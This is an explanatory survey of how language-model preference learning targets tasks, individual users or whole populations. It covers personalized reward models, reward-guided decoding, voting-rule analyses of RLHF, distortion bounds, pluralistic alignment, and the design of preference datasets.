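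S has the same form as a task score with equal weights, but it measures user-level alignment, because the criteria change when a different person sends the same business plan and stay the same when the caterer asks for something else. The consistency check also tends to remove criteria that belong to the task. "Names the month in which the money runs out" would fail on her menus and her emails to suppliers, so PARL would drop it, while "uses sentences of under fifteen words" might be kept. An answer that misses the overdraft could then score 100 percent.

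The rubric may also describe her poorly. PARL's training contrasts her writing with text produced by models, not with text by other people, so a criterion such as "contains the odd typing error" could distinguish her writing from every imitation even though it also fits almost every other caterer's. And people do not always want to read what they would write. She may send blunt emails but prefer gentle feedback.

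### When does a personal model beat a shared one?

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. P-SOUPS has artificial users with opposite preferences about expertise, detail and style. In TL;DR, people chose between two summaries of a Reddit post, and the study used the five raters who had made the most choices. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models stand in for users. The table shows how accurately three of the methods predicted choices with the largest training sets. The last column gives results for a single model that learns preferences common to all users and a vector for each user.

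| Dataset | Pairs on which any user disagrees | One shared model | A separate model per user | One model with user vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 49% | 80% | 86% |
| Personal-LLM | 87% | 74% | 86% | 88% |
| TL;DR | 49% | 64% | 62% | 68% |

Separate models clearly outperform the shared model where users disagree a lot. On P-SOUPS, the shared model does no better than chance because the dataset's designers made the preferences cancel out. On TL;DR, the only dataset here with human choices, the shared model beats the separate ones. The majority's choice matches each of the five raters 81 to 87 percent of the time, so a shared model that predicted the majority perfectly would score far above any figure in the TL;DR row. Most of the possible improvement on TL;DR therefore doesn't depend on personal taste.

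Whether separate models outperform a shared one depends less on the amount of data than on how much users disagree. With 1,000 comparisons per user, separate models led the shared one by 24 points on P-SOUPS and 6 on Personal-LLM. On TL;DR, they were 3 points behind at 1,000 comparisons, 1 ahead at 10,000 and 2 behind at 35,000. Even 1,000 comparisons per user is around a hundred times as many as Ryan and colleagues usually had.

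A method designed to learn from small samples can need far less data. For new users in Personal-LLM, Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which trains on many small prediction problems, reached 83 percent accuracy with 30 comparisons and 85 percent with 100. That matches the accuracy of a separate model trained on all of a user's data. But GPO stayed at chance on P-SOUPS and never exceeded 59 percent on TL;DR, so the Personal-LLM result doesn't show that 30 comparisons are enough in general.

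Average accuracy also doesn't show which users benefit. One of the eight Personal-LLM users agreed with the majority only a third of the time. The shared model predicted this user's choices with 35 percent accuracy, and a separate model with 71 percent. The model with user vectors had the best average but was only 57 percent accurate for this user. VPL's accuracy matched the shared model's to two decimal places for all eight users, which suggests that it had learned nothing about them as individuals.

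Dong and colleagues also measured how this training affected a reward model's other abilities, and report a "personalization tax". They took a reward model that was already good at recognizing safe answers and sound reasoning, and trained it further on each dataset. After training on P-SOUPS, the separate models' accuracy fell from 92 to 82 percent on safety and from 84 to 77 percent on reasoning. The shared model trained on the same data fell further, to 70 and 58 percent. On Personal-LLM the shared model again lost more, and on TL;DR the separate models lost nothing. The losses seem to come from training on these preference data, and fitting a model to one person made them smaller.

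Evidence from real conversations is less favorable to personal models. On PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots, Ryan and colleagues found that a shared reward model with no information about the user predicted users' choices better than VPL, PAL or GPO. The shared model had the advantage of training on all the available data, including data from users who had made too few choices to personalize for.

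### A good ranking can still give bad guidance

All these figures describe how well a reward model ranks answers that already exist. The caterer needs a system that writes a good one. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, argue that training a separate policy for every user costs too much. A developer would more likely keep one policy and use each person's reward model to steer it. In reward-guided decoding, the policy proposes several likely next tokens (words or parts of words), and the system takes the one with the highest value of

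log π(token | text so far) + λ · r_u(token | text so far)

where λ sets the strength of the steering. This asks a lot of a reward model that learned from finished answers. A draft that begins "Your plan has" is not yet short or long, or warm or cool.

Ordinary accuracy tests the reward model alone, so Rezk and colleagues propose policy accuracy, which tests the combined score that the system uses when it writes. They take pairs of finished answers for which they know the user's choice, add up this score over all the tokens in each answer, and count how often the preferred answer gets the higher total.

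The two measures often differ. On TL;DR, a method that gives each user a separate small network ranked 77 percent of pairs correctly. Combined with the policy, it ranked only 50 to 55 percent correctly, below the 62 to 65 percent that the policy achieved alone. LoRe fell only from 83 to 81 percent. Across methods, the rank correlation between the two measures was between 0.08 and 0.31, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was also weak on PRISM, where no personal reward model ranked answers as well as the shared one.

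Policy accuracy still concerns answers that somebody else has written. To test what a model writes itself, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, in which a model reads the abstract of a research paper and writes a title, and the researchers compare its wording with the title the author chose. The shared reward model ranked titles correctly 85 percent of the time and LoRe's personal one 66 percent, but steering a 7-billion-parameter policy with them gave nearly the same overlap with the authors' titles, 45.96 and 45.97 points respectively, compared with 45.46 without steering. Putting similar examples of the author's past choices in the prompt worked better, with an overlap of 48.90. The shared reward model scored the titles it had steered above the unsteered ones 99.9 percent of the time, so a developer who used it to evaluate the steering would not have seen how little the overlap improved.

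This is strong evidence that ranking accuracy does not predict the quality of what a steered model writes, but weaker evidence about personalization. The rejected title in each pair belongs to another paper on a similar subject, so a model can probably find the right one by matching title to abstract, which is part of the task and requires no knowledge of the author. Similarly, some of the gain from past examples may come from seeing what titles in the field look like.

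Examples in the prompt don't always work either. When Dong and colleagues tried them with Llama-2-7B, an older model, its predictions of users' choices were close to random. In tests by Rezk and colleagues, examples outperformed reward models only when the policy had at least 3 billion parameters.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested whether each user's fitted parameters made a difference. A reward model chose the best of 64 candidate texts for each user, first with that user's parameters and then with another user's. For every trained method, including VPL, PAL, PReF, LoRe and the paper's own, the swap changed the score on a measure of overlapping wording by at most 0.0008. On that data, the methods worked about as well with another user's parameters as with the user's own.

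Where the personal part does affect the reward, a policy may learn to exploit it. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a reward model built from one person's limited feedback can overfit to past judgments and exaggerate extreme preferences. If the caterer's few choices all favored short answers, the highest-scoring answer might be a single word.

### New users and changing preferences

For a user with no history, Chen and colleagues suggest starting from the average of all the users PAL already knows, which uses a population-level answer as a guess about an individual. The caterer would get the warm page that most raters like until she had made enough choices to move her weights. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) has a language model propose the starting weights from whatever the system knows about the person. That could spare her some of the warmth she doesn't want, but if the system knows only her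 age and occupation, the guess will be about people of that age and occupation. Ryan and colleagues found that past choices predicted new ones better than demographic details did with their largest model, but worse with their smallest.

*PerSPL* (2026) deals with users who have made only a few choices. It trains a reward model on those choices, uses the model to predict the user's preferences among a large pool of unlabeled answers, and adds the confident predictions to the training data. This provides more data without asking the user more questions, but training on a confident early mistake can reinforce it.

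Changes over time are harder to handle, because a single set of weights gives old and recent choices equal influence. Suppose the caterer picks the short answer three times out of four in January, and the long one three times out of four in June. The best weight on brevity is then zero, the same as if she had never cared about length. A system could discount older choices, but that would leave it less data to learn from. PARL's consistency check also makes recent changes hard to capture, since a taste she acquired last month will not show in most of her history.

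Some apparent change in a user's preferences is noise. Dong and colleagues cite research showing that people answer less consistently when they have no strong view or the options are nearly the same, but they could not measure this for the TL;DR raters. Ryan and colleagues note that academic researchers also have no large record of the same people returning over hundreds of conversations. These studies therefore cannot show whether any of the methods would detect that a user had changed her mind.

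### Simulated users

Because real histories are scarce, much of this research relies on artificial people. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, collected eight good answers to each of 10,402 requests and scored them with ten existing reward models. A simulated user is a random set of weights on those ten scores:

R_i(x, y) = Σ_b w_i,b · RM_b(x, y)

This makes it possible to create thousands of simulated users who can answer any number of questions. They disagree with each other more than users simulated the usual way, by telling a model to answer as, say, a retired teacher. The most popular answer won a majority among the PersonalLLM users for about half of the requests, compared with about 90 percent of requests among the usual simulated users. Zollo and colleagues offer the dataset for testing methods and say they do not claim to depict human behavior faithfully.

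Reward factorization assumes this same formula, a user's weights times shared features. A factorized model that does well on these simulated users has recovered weights that the designers chose, which does not show that real people's preferences have this form. These users are also perfectly consistent, and their preferences never change. Each "individual" is a blend of ten population-level standards, because the ten reward models were meant to capture preferences in general.

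Researchers still depend on such data. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests its method on PersonalLLM and on two datasets by Poddar and colleagues in which each artificial user cares about one quality. In the smaller dataset, one user always picks the more helpful answer and the other always picks the more honest one. A method scores better on this dataset if it learns that the first user puts helpfulness ahead of honesty. This scoring treats honesty as a matter of taste, like brevity, but a caterer who picks the more encouraging of two answers has not asked for false figures.

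## What happens when many people's preferences become one target?

When developers train one reward model on comparisons from many people, they are in effect holding an election. Each comparison is a vote for one answer over another, and the training formula determines how the votes count. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that designers often adopt a voting rule this way without meaning to.

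### How training counts the votes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which rule it is. The Borda count ranks each option by how often it beats the others across all voters. If p(a, c) is the share of people who prefer answer a to answer c, then

Borda(a) = average of p(a, c) over all the other answers c

A reward model trained with Bradley–Terry on pooled comparisons scores answer a above answer b exactly when a has the higher Borda count. This theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, and that the model can give any answer any score.

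The proof starts from the best-fitting scores, where a small change to any one score cannot improve the fit. Calculus turns that into a condition on every answer a:

Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c p(a, c)

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for answer a when it is compared once with every other answer, and the right side is the number it actually gets. Training therefore matches each answer's total wins, but not necessarily its result against any particular rival. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted wins against every rival, so the answers with the most wins must have the highest scores.

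Real training meets these conditions only roughly. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a linear reward model, which scores an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features, cannot always reproduce the Borda count. If some answers appear in the data more often than others, wins against the common ones also count for more.

### Five people and three colors

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three people rank blue first, then red, then green. A color earns a point each time somebody ranks it above another color, so red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five people rank blue first.

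Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these votes gives scores of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green.

| Comparison | People who prefer the first color | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red or green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue or green | 60% | 78% |
| Blue or red | 60% | 42% |

The model gets red's total right, since 58 and 82 percent add up to the same 1.4 wins as 40 and 100 percent, but it predicts the wrong winner between blue and red.

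Maura-Rivero and colleagues drew 2,048 comparisons from this population and used them to train Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, to name a favorite color. Ordinary RLHF made it answer red almost every time. When they removed green from the options, RLHF made it answer blue, although nobody's preference between red and blue had changed. In a chatbot, including a third draft that nobody likes best could likewise determine which of two good drafts the policy learns to write.

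Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, looked for the same sensitivity in real opinions. They estimated group preferences from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions and calculated Borda rankings while varying how often each option appeared in comparisons. This variation could change the ranking on 306 questions and the winner on 136.

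Red is still a defensible choice. Everybody ranks it first or second, while two of the five rank blue last, so a developer who wants an answer that few people dislike might prefer red. A more practical objection to the Borda count is that it rewards insincere votes. If two of blue's supporters pretended to prefer green to red, red would drop to 5 points and blue would win with 6. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, consider this problem less pressing for chatbots, where there are very many possible answers and the result is a scoring rule, not a single winner.

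In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works so well in practice if it fails such basic tests of a voting rule. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), they prove that RLHF does follow the majority on each pair if a single person labels each comparison. But the majority is then just that person's choice, so the result seems to concern the labels in the dataset more than the population behind them. If one of the five people, picked at random, compares blue with red, the label has a 40 percent chance of favoring red.

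### How much can the average user lose?

Comparisons also leave out how strongly people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. This slightly benefits the majority but does much greater harm to the students who need the grant.

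Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss. They suppose that each answer gives each user a utility between 0 and 1, and that a user prefers x to y with probability σ(s · (u(x) − u(y))). The number s, which they write as β, sets how reliably choices follow utility. They then define

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility after training

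in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half of what they could have had.

Suppose s is 5 and one student in five gets a utility of 1 from the answer about the grant and 0 from any other. The remaining students get 0 from the grant answer and 0.1 from any other. The students who need the grant pick that answer 99 percent of the time, and the others pick it 38 percent of the time, so overall it wins almost exactly half its comparisons. The other answers also tie with each other. But the grant answer has an average utility of 0.20, and every other answer has 0.08. Collecting more anonymous votes wouldn't reveal this difference, because the votes look just like those of students who don't care which answer they get.

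Gölz and colleagues use a population like this to prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

when there are many possible answers. For s = 5 this is about 2.5. One method reaches that limit. It is Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which trains a policy whose answers hold their own against those of any rival policy. For RLHF with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, their upper limit was the square of this expression, or about 6.4. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, brought it down to twice the expression, or about 5.1.

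The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model can make the distortion much worse. Suppose raters nearly always compare answers A and B with a third answer C, which the starting model almost never writes. The reward model then learns how A and B do against C, but little about how they compare with each other. Because the penalty stops the policy from writing C, only the choice between A and B matters, and the reward model may rank them wrongly. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can then grow exponentially with s, while NLHF's earlier guarantee still holds.

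In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to this mismatch between the answers being compared and the answers the starting model writes. If the two match, and training caps extreme rewards, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. If they don't match, the loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This makes RLHF look much better than the 2025 result did, and it gives developers a reason to collect comparisons of answers that their own model writes. All these bounds are for the worst possible population, and a real one may lose much less.

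### Averaging over types of user

Shirali and colleagues start by asking which policy a developer should want when one policy has to serve all users. They divide users into types with similar preferences and argue for averaging the types' scores. Their argument is that only differences between scores affect the choices the Bradley–Terry model predicts, so a sound rule for combining scores should ignore a constant added to all of one type's scores.

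Suppose type 1 scores two answers at 1 and 2, and type 2 scores them at 4 and 2. A rule that rates each answer by its lower score, the one from the less satisfied type, gives the first answer 1 and the second 2, so it picks the second. Now add 3 to both of type 1's scores. The ratings become 4 and 2, so the rule picks the first answer, even though type 1 still prefers the second by the same margin. The first answer's average is half a point higher both times. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' scores avoids this problem. They favor weighting everyone equally because anything else needs a strong justification, though they accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

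*The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to support summing utilities. The theorem assumes that individuals and society both choose rationally under risk, that society treats people alike, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities.

Averages have weaknesses too. An average gives more influence to the people with the most extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous. The Bradley–Terry model also infers the strength of a preference from how consistently someone chooses, so a user who finds a choice easy will look like one who cares about it deeply.

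Anonymous comparisons are not enough to find the average, as the grant example shows. Shirali and colleagues work out what more information about the raters would allow. Even two labels from the same person help to tell disagreement from indecision. People who disagree will tend to repeat their choice when asked again, and undecided people won't. With enough such pairs, developers can estimate V, the variance across users in how far they favor one answer, and use it to correct the usual formula:

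share who prefer the first answer ≈ σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · V

Here m is the first answer's average lead, and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. Ordinary training in effect sets V to zero. The correction is approximate, but it brings the policy closer to the average.

An exact solution is to collect a label from every type on every comparison. If two types favor an answer by d₁ and d₂ points, the odds that both pick it rather than both reject it are e^(d₁ + d₂). Unanimous choices therefore reveal the sum of the leads, from which the average can be calculated. However, Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the policy directly on such labels, without a reward model, can find the right policy only if it discards every comparison on which the types disagree. Developers can avoid this waste by training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores,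 which means using user-level models to build a population-level target.

In a test with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short or medium-length texts, training on unanimous labels raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6 to 93.9 percent. This confirms the theory in a case where the types were known, but real raters aren't already sorted into types.

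### Other rules and what they give up

Another example from Shirali and colleagues, about summaries, has three types of equal size.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Lowest | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average favors short or long summaries, while the Borda count favors medium ones. Shirali and colleagues criticize the Borda count for promoting mediocrity. But a medium summary is the only one that leaves nobody with 0, so the criticism holds only for someone who already accepts the average as the goal.

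Maura-Rivero and colleagues prefer maximal lotteries, a voting rule that returns probabilities over the answers. The rule chooses probabilities so that an answer drawn from them wins, on average, at least as many votes as it loses against an answer drawn from any other set of probabilities. If one answer beats every rival in a head-to-head vote, it gets all the probability, as blue does in the five-person example and medium narrowly does in the table. If three people's rankings form a circle, so that red beats green, green beats blue and blue beats red, each color gets a third. NLHF approximates this rule. In the Gemma experiment, a related training method produced blue almost every time for the five voters. For the circle, it produced each color about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one arbitrary color.

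Under this rule, a narrow majority can still decide every answer, so the two people who rank blue last get blue every time. When there is no clear winner, two users who make the same request may get different answers by chance.

A developer can instead protect the worst-off group by choosing the policy π that solves

maximize over π: the lowest average utility of any group under π

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists MaxMin-RLHF, a method of this kind, among the methods that make the counting rule more explicit. In the admissions example, MaxMin-RLHF would favor telling students about the grant. But it ignores any gain to the other groups, however large, unless the worst-off group gains too. It also requires someone to define the groups and put their scores on a common scale. The example of adding 3 points showed that choices alone cannot establish that scale.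 *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) explores something in between by studying whether the best distortion guarantee can hold for many overlapping groups at once.

The remaining option is to match the spread of opinion. If 70 percent of users like a warm tone and 30 percent a blunt one, the policy is warm 70 percent of the time. This still reflects the minority's preference, but fewer users get the tone they like. If the policy picks the tone at random for each user, the chance of a match is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 percent, while an always-warm policy would satisfy 70 percent. Matching makes more sense for reporting what people think, as in a simulated survey, than for helping them.

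### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers use the term "pluralistic alignment" for methods that treat disagreement as part of the target. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three kinds and illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

- **Overton pluralism** means covering the range of views that people support. The answer would set out the case for a broad expansion, an expansion with exemptions and no change.
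- **Steerable pluralism** means following a stated perspective faithfully. Asked to put access for people with limited mobility first, the model would reason from that priority.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a stated population does. If 50 percent want a broad expansion, 30 percent want exemptions and 20 percent want no change, the model's answers should show the same shares.

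Each kind of pluralism needs its own evidence. For Overton pluralism, Wu and Bodhwani measure coverage, the share of people's views that the answer includes, and validity, the share of views in the answer that people actually hold. A model can raise its coverage by listing every position it can generate, but including views that nobody holds lowers its validity. For steerable pluralism, a model told to answer as a farmer has to move closer to what farmers say, because a changed answer could still be a caricature. If the perspective is one person's own, the task becomes user-level alignment.

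A common measure of distributional pluralism is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. If 70, 20 and 10 percent of a group choose three answers, and a model predicts 70, 30 and 0, the distance is only 0.1, even though the model predicts that nobody chooses an answer that one person in ten chose.

### When the total is right and the groups are wrong

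In the earlier example of two equal groups, a model swapped the groups' preferences and still matched the total. The table shows how often each group chooses option A, and adds a model that ignores the groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total | Error in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | |
| Model that swaps the groups | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Model that ignores the groups | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

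Both models match the total exactly, so testing the total cannot distinguish them from a model that gets both groups right. The errors cancel only because the groups are the same size. If the first group made up 70 percent of the population, the true total would be 0.62 and the swapping model would predict 0.38. A model that passed the test on one population could therefore fail on another that has the same two groups in different proportions.

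Checking each group separately reveals both models' errors, but smaller groups make the tests noisier. With 25 respondents split about evenly between two answers, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. Wu and Bodhwani therefore want researchers to report group sizes. They also want tests to include questions on which the groups agree, because a model can invent differences. A model's stated percentages, its sampled answers and the probabilities it assigns to the options can all differ, so matching a group's answers on one of these measures doesn't establish a match on the others.

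A system could match every group perfectly and still not suit the caterer, so somebody has to compare its answers with her own choices to find out whether it does.

### Where one answer has to serve everybody

Some decisions have to be made once for everyone. A company must choose a default tone before it knows who is writing, a public notice has only one text, and a rule about dangerous requests would do little if each user could change it. Shirali and colleagues give two reasons for using a single policy. The system may be unable to tell which type of user it is serving, and a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety may matter more than individual preference. Gârbacea's objection that developers should not combine preferences at all is weaker here, because any choice will favor some people over others. An explicit rule for combining preferences at least lets people see how the choice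 was made.

A good rule for combining preferences doesn't ensure that the preferences come from the right people. Dai and Fleisig point out that in an ordinary election, a fixed set of voters judges a fixed list of candidates. In RLHF, each rater sees a few pairs, the raters may not resemble the users, and the reward model has to score answers that nobody has judged. If the raters share a bias, such as a liking for answers that agree with them, every rule described here can pass it on. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* concludes that a reward model trained on an unrepresentative group of contractors does not express society's preferences. Even when the estimates are sound, Shirali and colleagues would use the resulting policy as a tool for making decisions, not as evidence of what the population wants.

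## Can the three be told apart in practice?

A skeptic could say that there is only one problem here. The person, the situation and the wording of the request are all context, and a system with enough context would give the right answer. The mathematics allows this. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a single variable, z, for hidden context, meaning anything that affected a rater's choice but is missing from the data. It can stand for the rater's identity, the day of the week, the instructions the rater was following or a random slip. The share of choices that favor answer a over answer b is then an average over z:

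P(a chosen over b) = average over z of O(a, b, z)

Here O is 1 if a is better in context z, 0 if b is better, and ½ if they tie. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) show in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that, in the extreme case, the context can be a sentence that names the preferred answer. Predicting the preference is then trivial, but finding the context is as hard as writing the answer.

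One formula can cover all three aims because its variable can stand for anything, but it doesn't specify what a developer should record, when to reuse that record or whom to ask when an answer is wrong. The three aims differ on each of these points.

| | Task | User | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | A competent check of the answer against the request | One person's choices across requests and occasions | Choices from a sample of a stated population, and a counting rule |
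| Where a lesson carries over | To anyone who makes the same kind of request | To the same person's other requests, if the taste is stable | To the same population, but not to each member |
| Who can correct an error | Somebody competent in the task | That person | The population, or whoever chose it and the rule |

A system that learns from the caterer's plan that an unpaid invoice is not cash should apply that lesson to another caterer's plan. If it learns that she likes blunt feedback, it should apply that only to her own plans. A developer who labels both lessons "context" still has to decide which one applies to other users.

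### Three explanations for the same 60 percent

Suppose a company shows its users a short answer and a long one, and 60 percent of the recorded choices favor the short one. Perhaps 60 percent of people always want short answers and the rest always want long ones. Perhaps everyone wants a short answer when they are in a hurry, which is 60 percent of the time, and a long one otherwise. Or perhaps everyone is nearly indifferent and picks the short answer with probability 0.6 each time.

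An ordinary reward model reflects only the overall share, so it gives the short answer the same lead in all three cases. Asking more people doesn't help either, because two people picked at random agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 percent, whichever explanation is true. To tell the cases apart, the company has to ask the same person twice, on independent occasions, and record whether they were in a hurry.

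| | Fixed tastes | Hurry | Near-indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that favor the short answer | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Two people agree with each other | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| One person agrees with their own earlier choice | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Short choices among people in a hurry | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Short choices among people with time | 60% | 0% | 60% |

Each explanation calls for a different system. If tastes are fixed, the system should remember what each user likes, which it can learn from a single choice. This is user-level alignment. If hurry is the cause, the system should treat everyone alike, looking for signs of hurry or asking whether the user wants the quick version. This is task-level alignment, because the need for a short answer comes from the situation. If people are nearly indifferent, no system can do better than always giving the short answer, which matches 60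 percent of choices. One default for everyone is then enough, and the company might reasonably choose it on other grounds, such as cost.

Guessing the wrong cause can lead the system to serve users badly. Suppose the company assumes that users have fixed tastes and builds a profile from three choices per user. If the real cause is hurry or indifference, about 22 percent of users will have picked the short answer all three times by chance, and about 6 percent the long one, so more than a quarter would look perfectly consistent. If hurry is the cause, the system would then give short answers to some people who have time to read.

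The occasions have to be independent because a person who is in a hurry now will probably still be in a hurry in five minutes. Two questions asked that close together would make a temporary hurry look like a lasting preference.

Real preferences are probably a mixture. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. This rose to 74 percent when they had first called one answer much better, and fell to 59 percent when they had called it slightly better.

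If each person picks their usual favorite with the same probability q every time, then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.68, which gives q = 0.8. Even a system that knew everyone's usual favorite would then match only about 80 percent of their recorded choices. This figure is rough because it comes from ten people and the researchers also counted a move to "about the same" as a change. Slight preferences were less consistent, which suggests that some choices changed because people were nearly indifferent. The researchers didn't record what else had changed in those three days, so the effect of circumstances is unknown.

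### What data does a claim need?

The example leads to a list of what a preference dataset must contain before anyone can use it to tell the explanations apart.

- Several raters for each request, with an identifier for each rater. Otherwise, a difference between two people could be a difference between the things they asked.
- Several requests for each rater, to show whether a taste carries over from one request to another.
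- Repeats on separate occasions, to show whether the taste is stable.
- A record of the situation, such as the purpose of the request or the time available, to separate changing needs from indifference.

The candidate answers also have to differ in the ways that people's preferences do. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, no number of raters will reveal this difference. In tests of 21 models on everyday requests, sets of four answers usually contained none that leaned towards traditional values.

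The same paper presents Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, and compares it with PRISM and with HH, an older Anthropic dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Choices linked to individual raters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Raters per request | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 requests |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
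| Written reasons | No | For each conversation | For 44% of comparisons |

HH fails almost every item on the list. It also pools ratings made under two sets of instructions, since some raters were looking for the most helpful answer and others for the least harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on it that predicts a spread of scores for each answer instead of one number. The spread revealed conflicts between the two goals, although the model wasn't told which instructions applied. But a wide spread shows only that something affecting the ratings is missing from the data, because raters' fixed tastes or hurry would produce the same spread.

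Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recorded much more about the person. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and values, then held about six conversations on subjects of their choice, two of them unguided, two about their values and two about something controversial. They rated the answers of up to four models to their opening message. Because participants wrote their own requests, the effect of who is asking is hard to separate from the effect of what they ask. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this with an invented case in which men seem to dislike GPT-4 because they ask more about aliens and GPT-4 answers those questions poorly.

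To get around this, the researchers looked at groups of participants who had asked nearly the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants had asked whether God exists. Differences between people persisted within such groups, which is some evidence for user-level preferences, but the participants did not all see the same answers, and nobody rated the same answers again later. PRISM is also poorly suited to studying a preference for short answers, because the researchers told every model to stay under about 50 words.

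Community Alignment fills two of the gaps. At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 requests, and the typical rater completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. To get more varied answers, the researchers had one model write several at once and told it to represent diverse values. Raters' written reasons may sometimes mention the situation, such as wanting a quick answer, but the designers don't list repeat judgments by the same person or a systematic record of the situation among the dataset's features. The dataset can therefore show that people disagree about the same answers, and whether a person's choices follow a pattern, but not whether that person would make the same choice next week.

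Repeating a question doesn't show whether raters understand it the same way. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each will answer consistently, and a developer will mistake their different readings of the instruction for different tastes. To detect this, researchers have to ask raters what they understood, or compare how different groups respond to several questions about the same quality. The remedy is to clarify the instruction rather than build a personal model for each rater.

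Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. They recommend excluding responses that reflect no real preference, or giving them less weight. But the same filter could discard answers from people with good reasons to change their minds. In the hurry example, each person's answers match each other only 52 percent of the time, although every choice fits the person's needs exactly. A developer should therefore check for missing information about the situation before discarding inconsistent answers.

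### Why do raters disagree?

Pitis and colleagues cite evidence that people who compare the same two answers agree only about 65 percent of the time. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the reasons in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several raters per pair. They set aside pairs on which raters had only slight preferences or called a tie. Raters still disagreed on 39 percent of all pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2.

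The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes, several of which could apply at once. Length was the most common, at 38 percent of the MultiPref sample and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting accounted for 20 and 32 percent, an underspecified task for 20 and 22 percent, and errors in the answers for 14 and 24 percent. They concluded that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not raters' mistakes.

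Some of these causes point to a particular aim. One user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described what such a server does, and the other imitated its command line. A clearer request would settle which answer was wanted, so this disagreement concerns the task. A preference between two comic poems about refried beans probably reflects personal taste. When raters disagree because some of them missed an error, the remedy is better checking.

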